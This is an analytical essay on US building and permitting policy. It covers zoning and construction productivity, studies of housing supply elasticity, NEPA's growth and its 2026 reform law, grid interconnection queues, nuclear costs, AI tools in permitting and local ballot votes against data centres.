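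*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) proposes that land-use regulation is part of the cause because it keeps builders small. In the paper's model, larger projects are less likely to be approved. If a project of 100 homes has a 30% chance of approval and a project of ten homes has an 80% chance, the large project yields 30 homes on average, while ten small ones yield 80. Builders therefore choose small projects. Their firms stay small because managers cannot supervise dozens of sites, and small firms have little reason to invest in technology. A rule that made it costly to enter the industry would instead leave fewer, larger firms.

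The history of home building fits the argument that regulation holds it back. Homes started per construction worker hardly changed from 1900 to the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell while local land-use controls were spreading. The earlier rise shows that home building can become more productive. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* reports that car production rose from 4.8 cars per worker per year in 1939 to around 25 in 2020. The share of homes in large developments has fallen by over a third since the 1960s. Two-fifths of workers in single-family home building are now in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing.

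The size of the effect is much less certain. Firms with at least 500 employees build four times as many homes per worker as firms with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that home builders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers. This assumes that half of the link between size and productivity is causal, but the link also reflects productive builders growing larger. Across places, an increase in regulatory strictness equal to the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco is associated with only about 5% less revenue per construction worker. It would take about ten such increases to produce a 40% fall. Revenue may understate the gap, because builders in strict places can charge more for the same work, but to explain a fall that large, regulation would need to have had a much larger effect over time than it appears to have across places.

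### Are strict cities dearer because they are strict?

Low productivity raises the cost of building a home. Zoning can also raise prices by limiting how many homes there are, even if each is cheap to build. Most economists think zoning limits explain why some American cities are so expensive. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland dispute this in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (2025).

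The argument depends on the elasticity of housing supply, the percentage by which the number of homes grows when prices rise by 1%. Suppose people in two cities want 3% more homes at current prices, and each 1% rise in price reduces the number they want by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, prices rise by 1% and the housing stock by 2%, while with an elasticity of 0.5, prices rise by 2% and the stock by 1%. Growing demand should therefore raise prices more and add fewer homes in a strictly regulated city than in a permissive one.

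Louie and colleagues looked for this pattern in American metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020. They divided them into more and less constrained halves by each of four standard measures, including an index of land-use regulation. In both halves, an extra percentage point of income growth went with 0.5 to 0.6 points more growth in house prices. Growth in the number of homes also differed little between the halves. They got the same results for rents, for the period since 1980, and for the jump in demand that followed the shift to remote work.

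Real house prices in San Francisco grew by 2.4% a year and income per person by 2.2%. In Houston, prices grew by 1% and income by 0.83%. Prices rose slightly faster than incomes in both cities. Louie and colleagues say in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that this is what one would expect if the two cities had equal housing supply elasticities. They do not deny that new homes lower prices, or that zoning matters to a particular neighbourhood.

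Murray and Helm observed that everyone in the argument over the paper seemed to read it in line with their existing views. Salim Furth objected that a city's total income depends on how much housing it allows, because building attracts more people. Louie and colleagues reject this in *Response to Furth* (2025), and their results also hold for income per person. But income per person also depends on housing, since high rents drive poorer people out and raise the city's average. Their better defence is that if supply curves really differ, prices and quantities should still move along different curves, whatever is shifting demand.

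Furth also pointed out that prices grew faster on average in constrained cities than in less constrained ones with the same income growth. Louie and colleagues answer that there is no matching gap in the number of homes. In their February 2026 revision, they suggest that demand for better housing, rather than more housing, helps explain the pattern.

Their results weaken the popular contrast between California and Texas, but they are weaker evidence about regulation as a whole, because a comparison between cities cannot detect the effect of a rule that nearly all of them share. If every American city made building equally hard, supply elasticities would be the same everywhere and too low. Louie and his co-authors accept that the measures of strictness may also be poor. Poor measures would make their results less damaging to the theory that regulation holds back housing, but would also weaken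 the finding by D'Amico and colleagues, who use the same regulatory index, that strict places have smaller and less productive builders.

### What happens when rules change

Reforms are a more direct test than comparisons between cities. Boston Review cites a 2023 study that found an average increase of 0.8% in the local housing stock three to nine years after zoning reforms, with wide variation. The gain is small, but many upzoning reforms, which allow more homes on a piece of land, are themselves small.

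Auckland, New Zealand, tried a much larger reform in 2016, when it upzoned about three-quarters of its residential land. The economists Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared permits in upzoned areas with permits elsewhere in the city. They attributed nearly 22,000 extra homes over five years to the reform, about 4% of the city's stock. Critics reply that nobody knows how many homes developers would have built anyway, or how many they moved from one part of the city to another, though the estimate allows for some of this movement. Even if the estimate is right, 4% in five years is a substantial gain, but at that rate it would take a long time to undo decades of shortage.

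On 30 June 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that exempt most housing on urban sites of up to 20 acres from CEQA, provided it fits local plans. The exemption removes the grounds for the lawsuit that Klein describes, but zoning still limits what a developer may propose. Completed homes are a poor measure of the results so far, because a large block approved in late 2025 could easily still be under construction. Permit numbers will respond sooner, but they also depend on interest rates and material prices, so a fair test would compare California's permits with those of other states over the same months.

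Klein has conceded that easier permitting may not be enough. Asked on 99% Invisible what he would change in the book, he said it should have covered financing and construction costs in more depth. Officials in places with faster permitting had told him that none of their projects made financial sense at current interest rates. In those places, permits were no longer the main obstacle, at least for the moment. But cheaper loans would not have helped while permits were unobtainable, so permits and financing can each be the main obstacle at different times.

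### Profit, public investment and who gets heard

Critics on the left think money matters more than procedure. In *An Abundant Blindspot*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Watkins (2025) argues that companies choose scarcity because they profit from it. Watkins also argues that Klein and Thompson are nostalgic about an age of building that did terrible harm. Workers built the Hoover Dam in about five years, and scores of them died. Watkins fears that industries will use the language of abundance to shut the public out of decisions.

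Klein answers that procedure is itself a tool of the powerful. Residents of rich neighbourhoods can hire lawyers to keep flats out, and lobbyists know how to use public comment periods that most people have never heard of. This is a strong reply in housing, because existing homeowners are the obvious winners from scarcity and exercise much of their power through hearings and lawsuits.

A Boston Review essay raises the more damaging objection that private developers build only when they expect a better return than they could get elsewhere. Austin's boom lowered rents modestly, and developers then cut back sharply. Looser rules can thus bring more homes without making them cheap. The essay also notes that California at times permitted more homes than Texas in 2004 and 2005, when its zoning was no looser. This point is weaker than it looks, because California had more than one and a half times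 as many people as Texas, so similar totals meant less building per resident.

The alternative proposed in Boston Review is public investment modeled on the New Deal. In 1935 about one American farm in ten had electricity. Private utilities estimated that rural lines would cost $1,500 to $2,000 a mile and saw no profit in them. A federal agency lent money to customer-owned co-operatives and simplified the designs, which cut the cost to as little as $430 a mile. By 1955 more than nine farms in ten had power. Thompson would hardly object, since he told DiResta and colleagues that he differs from libertarians in believing that only government can do certain jobs. But the book gives public building a smaller role than its praise of the New Deal suggests.

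Adler, writing in a Cato Institute magazine, criticizes abundance from the other side. Adler argues that a government that builds quickly is close to a fantasy, because officials spend other people's money and the public will always insist on rules about how they spend it. Rural electrification fits this argument poorly, but California's high-speed rail line supports it. Voters approved the line in 2008 at an estimated $33 billion, the estimate has since reached $110 billion, and by 2025 no passenger had ridden on it.

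Klein said on Conversations with Tyler that the objection that troubles him most is about citizens' say in what gets built. He wants people to be able to say that a project will harm them, but those who turn up to oppose a block of flats already live on the street, while the people who would move in are absent. He admits he does not know where to strike the balance.

### Robots on building sites

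Dourado doubted that construction robots would help much, and by late 2026 there was little evidence that they had made finished homes cheaper. Robots can lay bricks, finish plasterboard or mark out floor plans, but each is one job among dozens. If bricklaying makes up 5% of the cost of a house, a machine that halves that cost saves 2.5% of the total. The real cost of building a standard house, excluding land, had already risen by 18% between 1985 and 2021, according to D'Amico and colleagues.

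Their account of small builders may explain why robots have spread slowly. A $500,000 machine adds $50,000 to the cost of each house if a firm uses it to build ten houses, and $500 if the firm builds a thousand. Rules that keep projects small can therefore keep robots off building sites, even if the rules don't mention robots. Renting would spread the cost, and a robot that could do most of the jobs on one small site wouldn't need a large project to pay for itself. Better AI could plausibly make such a robot possible, which is the best reason to think Dourado's doubt may not last.

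Cheaper construction would not guarantee cheaper homes. Suppose a house in a city that restricts homebuilding sells for $1.2 million, including $400,000 for the structure, and robots cut the cost of the structure by a quarter. If the city allows no more houses than before, buyers will keep bidding $1.2 million, and most of the $100,000 saving will go to whoever owns the land.

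## Energy projects, data centres and the 2026 permitting law

Most housing rules are local. Power lines, pipelines and wind farms often also need federal approval, which is subject to NEPA, the environmental review law that Dourado and Crawford single out. Dourado tells its history in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Much more than you ever wanted to know about NEPA*.

### How a five-page law grew

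President Nixon signed NEPA, a five-page law, on 1 January 1970. Its key sentence requires federal agencies to include a "detailed statement" of environmental effects with any major action that significantly affects the environment. An agency may still go ahead with a harmful project if it has described the harm. Congress never said how detailed the statement had to be. The first environmental impact statements were fewer than ten typed pages long, and nobody challenged them.

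In 1971 a federal appeals court threw out the Atomic Energy Commission's procedures for following NEPA, and the Commission stopped licensing nuclear plants for 18 months while it rewrote them. In 1974 another court ruled that the word "major" did not limit the law at all. Because giving a private company a federal permit counts as a federal action, NEPA came to cover much private building.

Judges usually defer to agencies and overturn only arbitrary decisions. But NEPA made the environmental impact statement a required step, so opponents could attack the statement instead of the decision. Suppose an agency approves a wind farm after a 300-page study that leaves out one species of bat. A judge who finds the approval reasonable could still block it until the agency had studied the bats. Agencies then add a chapter on bats to later studies, and opponents look for other omissions. The applicant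 pays for the study, so the agency has little reason to keep it short.

Regulations issued in 1978 also required an agency to write an environmental assessment before it could find that a project would have no significant effects. In 1991 a court treated these assessments as small impact statements that opponents could challenge. They often run to hundreds of pages, and the one for New York's plan to charge drivers entering Manhattan came to 4,007.

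Federal agencies wrote between 11,308 and 13,205 environmental assessments a year from 2012 to 2015, but they finish only 100 to 300 full environmental impact statements a year. Full statements therefore make up roughly 2% of substantive reviews. Their share of all federal actions is even smaller, because agencies exclude many routine actions from detailed study.

The 136 environmental impact statements that agencies finished in 2020 took 4.8 years on average. Those from 2013 to 2017 averaged 586 pages, plus 1,037 pages of appendices. Writers on permitting still quote these old numbers. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years and 150 pages for most statements, but it did not change court review, as the trade group BCSE points out. A 2025 budget law lets developers pay a fee to get a statement within a year, according to Power Magazine. That year the Supreme Court also told judges to scrutinize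 reviews less aggressively. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines and gas pipelines, has reported much shorter reviews, according to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Energy Priorities Reset the Rules for US Permitting* (2026). The average wait today is therefore probably well under five years.

Dourado proposed four reforms in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Bringing NEPA Back to Basics* (2023):

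1. Agencies could find that a project has no significant effect without writing a formal assessment.
2. Agencies would inform the public about environmental effects, but would no longer have to hold hearings or ask for comments.
3. Courts would send a faulty review back for correction while the project continued, unless the agency had broken the law egregiously or wilfully.
4. The president could exempt projects of the highest national interest.

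Dourado's most radical proposal is to end required hearings. He cites the example of Cape Wind, a proposed offshore wind farm near Cape Cod whose developer gave up in 2017 after 15 years of consultations, comments and lawsuits. A group funded by very wealthy local residents led the opposition. Dourado thinks the public can express its views through the press and elections instead.

### Are permits the main limit on energy?

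In a law review article, Hudson calls it a misconception that NEPA delays large infrastructure projects, arguing that full environmental impact statements are uncommon and that the analyses do not take unreasonably long. Court records partly support this. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites a Breakthrough Institute count of 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022, about 39 a year, or roughly one for every 300 substantive reviews.

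Large energy projects are much more exposed to lawsuits. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that opponents sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others. Lawsuits probably did not cause the whole 15-month gap, because opponents tend to sue over contentious projects, which would have been slow anyway. But the threat of a lawsuit also lengthens reviews that never reach a court, and counts of cases don't include that delay.

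A power plant with all its permits still has to connect to the grid. The grid operator studies whether the new plant would overload any lines and tells the developer what upgrades to pay for. At the end of 2024, about 2,290 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting in interconnection queues, nearly twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. Much of it will never be built, since developers file speculative requests. The median project completed between 2018 and 2024 took about four and a half years from request to operation, and in PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, the wait has exceeded eight years.

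Crawford quotes a source that blames the wait primarily on permitting. This is doubtful, because the grid studies and upgrades would take time even without NEPA. If a solar farm needs three years for its permits and five for its grid connection, and pursues both at once, halving the permit time would not make it open any sooner. Connection can also cost too much. Joule Post gives a median price of $1.69 per watt, or $169 million for a 100-megawatt solar farm, so a $30 million bill for grid upgrades would add 18%.

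Still, regulation shapes the queue. Federal rules govern how grid operators study connection requests and who pays, and the new lines that would relieve congestion need permits themselves. The queue is good evidence for the broad claim that weak institutions hold back energy, but much poorer evidence for blaming environmental review in particular.

Physical shortages also hold back data centres. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026, as reported by Asianet Newsable, lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory among the limits. Planned projects far exceed what the grid can support in Texas and Northern Virginia, and also in Denmark and Finland, where NEPA does not apply. If every American project got its permits tomorrow, developers would mostly bid up the price of the same transformers. Over several years,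 though, manufacturers would have more reason to expand if they could count on projects going ahead. So equipment may well be the binding constraint now, even if permits were a decade ago and become so again.

### Why reactors cost less in South Korea

Crawford cites an analysis of nuclear plants built since 2000, which found that costs in South Korea, Japan, China and India were about a quarter of those in the United States or Britain. Low wages might explain the difference for China and India, but not for Japan. All of these countries know how to build reactors, so a shortage of inventions doesn't explain why American ones are expensive.

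Crawford blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than half a billion dollars applying for design approval. It complained that it had to analyse accidents far less likely than the Commission's own threshold for a credible event.

But paperwork alone cannot explain a fourfold difference in cost. If an American plant costs $10 billion and its Korean equivalent $2.5 billion, a $500 million application accounts for only a fifteenth of the gap, and less if the company builds the same design again. Safety rules could add far more by requiring extra equipment or forcing changes during construction. South Korea has built similar reactors one after another with experienced crews, while the United States has finished only a handful since 2000. Britain doesn't have NEPA, yet building there is about as expensive as in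 America. The comparison therefore suggests that nuclear regulation, lack of practice or both raise American costs, but it can't separate the two, especially since strict regulation may have caused the loss of practice.

### What the 2026 law changes

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The House then passed it by 249 to 176, with at least 46 Democrats in favour (Heatmap, *The Big Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill Is Headed to Trump’s Desk*, 2026).

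Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, down from up to six years. Section 1110 of the original bill set this limit, according to Bookbinder's critical legal memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate ENR and EPW Democrats' official list of later amendments, *ENR and EPW Democrats’ Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, shows no change to it. The shorter deadline made headlines, but even Bookbinder has little objection to it, because anyone who has followed a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue.

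The change to courts' powers is far more important. If a judge finds a review inadequate, the only remedy is to send it back to the agency, and the permit stays in force in the meantime. For example, a wind farm can be built while the agency completes a missing study of bats. Plaintiffs must also have raised the issue themselves during the public comment period and must show "direct harm", which the bill does not define. The comment rule applies only to projects whose comment periods come after the signing.

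The bill should make reviews rarer and faster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), it lets agencies combine several exclusions to avoid a detailed study, or accept an equivalent state or tribal review. Applicants can go to court to enforce the deadlines. One penalty for missing a deadline is that the head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency finishes the work.

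Other provisions protect permits that developers already hold. An agency may revoke or reopen a permit only for listed reasons. Before the vote, the senators added harm to human health and the environment to the list. Democrats wanted permits protected because the Trump administration had been obstructing wind and solar projects. The Institute for Progress' *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty*, written in support of an earlier House bill, argues that neither party will vote for faster permits unless it trusts that the projects it likes will benefit.

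Beyond environmental review, the law also expands federal authority over the siting and approval of certain interstate power lines, which a single state could otherwise hold up. It includes measures to plan lines between regions and speed up the interconnection queue. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) adds that the law makes data centres pay the costs they impose on the grid. Suppose a data centre needs $100 million of new lines and the utility has 500,000 customers. Spreading the cost evenly would add $200 to each customer's bills, but under the law the data centre would have to pay it.

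### The objections

Many environmental groups think the law makes NEPA unenforceable. Sankar (2026), writing for Earthjustice, a non-profit that litigates environmental cases, argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that an agency has no reason to do a review properly if a bad review can't stop a project and a corrected one can't change the permit. The new rules also help coal mines and gas pipelines as much as wind farms.

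Supporters can reply that agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects in the Breakthrough Institute's count, and that those cases delayed the projects by 3.9 years on average. Most of that delay held up decisions that the courts found lawful. In the other 29%, though, the challengers were right, and they would now get a better document instead of a halt to construction. Dourado's version would have let judges stop a project when an agency had cheated. Congress left out that safeguard, which would have burdened honest agencies very little.

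Bookbinder concedes that the change is smaller than it looks. Judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over poor reviews, particularly after the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling, because agencies usually reach the same decision the second time. If he is right, both the damage critics fear and the time savings supporters hope for will be smaller than expected.

The rule on comments could be harsh on ordinary residents. Someone who realises only after the comment period that a pipeline will cross their spring can no longer sue over it under NEPA. A neighbour's comment about the spring helps only if the neighbour sues. Johnson (2026), in *Capito’s bill will speed up energy projects*, makes a similar complaint on behalf of West Virginians who already struggle to protect their homes from power lines and data centres.

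Several tribal groups opposed the bill even after senators changed its rules on consultation over historic sites, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said it undermined tribal sovereignty. In 2023, three tribes sued over a lithium mine at Thacker Pass in Nevada, arguing that the government had not consulted them adequately. A judge had already ruled mostly in the government's favour in an earlier case. Dourado describes the tribes' lawsuit as an example of public involvement creating grounds for litigation. For the tribes, it was a way to be heard at all, and a similar suit under NEPA could no longer stop a mine.

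Josh Harder, a California Democrat who voted for the bill, told Heatmap that it creates a level playing field on which clean energy will win. That outcome depends on costs, and the law doesn't guarantee it. Backers also argued that President Trump would not sign a version the critics liked better. In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, Vladeck (2026) welcomes the grid reforms but objects that the bill reached the Senate floor without a hearing. Vladeck, a law professor and Earthjustice trustee, wanted the next Congress to decide.

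### How much of Dourado's programme did Congress adopt?

| Dourado's proposal in 2023 | The 2026 law |
|---|---|
| No formal assessment before a finding of no significant effect | Keeps assessments, but lets agencies avoid them more often |
| No required hearings or comments | Writes public comment into NEPA |
| Projects continue while agencies correct faulty reviews | Adopts this, without an exception for egregious or wilful errors |
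| Presidential exemption for projects of national interest | Has no general exemption, but removes more kinds of action from NEPA |

Congress went further than Dourado on the courts and did the opposite of what he wanted on public comment. The combination is a little strange, because people can still object but lose most of their power to make an agency consider their objections.

The 2026 permitting law does not change local zoning, so it does not address Dourado's main complaint about housing. CBS News calls it the biggest overhaul of the federal process in decades. The contents list in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) covers water, endangered species, nuclear licensing, power lines and historic preservation, but has no title on zoning. A city council can still turn down a block of flats, and a county can still refuse a solar farm on private land. The Institute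 for Progress expects the law to help housing somewhat, presumably where a project needs federal money or a federal permit.

### Can AI speed up the permits?

Dourado's third premise was that AI does not loosen rules. In his NEPA proposals, he considered the most obvious counterexample, AI that writes environmental reviews. He wrote that even if AI could write them instantly, public involvement would still take months or years. Agencies have to announce hearings weeks ahead, wait for comments and have an employee read each one.

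Even so, AI could shorten reviews considerably without any change in the law. Suppose a review takes 24 months, with ten spent on writing and 14 on surveys, hearings and comments. Instant drafting would cut it to 14 months. AI could also search old reviews for reusable data and sort thousands of comments by subject. Congress evidently expects such gains, since the 2026 law sets common standards for agencies' digital review tools and orders prototypes of an electronic permitting system. It is too early to know how much time these will save.

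Opponents can use AI too. In November 2025 the Guardian described a British service called Objector, which charges £45 to find grounds for objecting to a planning application and write the letter. Handling more objections could use up the time that AI saves in drafting. If 10,000 people send an agency different comments on a power line and an official spends five minutes reading each, that takes more than 800 hours, or about five months of one person's work. AI could do most of the reading, but the agency would still have to respond to any serious new point.

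Under the 2026 law, opponents gain less from finding an omission in a review, because it no longer stops the project. But they can sue only over issues they raised themselves, so a careful opponent will raise every conceivable issue, which takes almost no effort with AI. Neither side's software affects the decision itself. A faster review helps a project that officials are willing to approve, but not one that they or their voters do not want.

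### Voters against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, which Political Wire reported. They sided against data centres in nearly every one. According to Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes count against the view that the obstacle is mainly procedure. Klein's complaint that hearings favour a few well-connected residents does not apply to a ballot, which gives every voter the same say, and most voters still said no. Neither shorter federal reviews nor better AI-written permit applications would have changed these results.

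Such measures reach the ballot mainly in places where opposition is already strong, so the votes do not show that most Americans oppose data centres everywhere. People who would benefit from a data centre but live elsewhere had no vote. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution. The new charges on data centres address part of the complaint about bills, but a large new customer can push up the price of electricity even after paying for its own power lines. The charges do not address water use or air pollution.

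Developers could try to win consent for a data centre by paying more local tax, using less water or cutting residents' bills. If that worked, it would show that the obstacle had been the terms on offer, and a town could change its mind without reforming its procedures. If residents refused even generous terms, the data centre could be built only if a higher level of government overruled them. Congress was willing to do that for some interstate power lines, but not for data centres.
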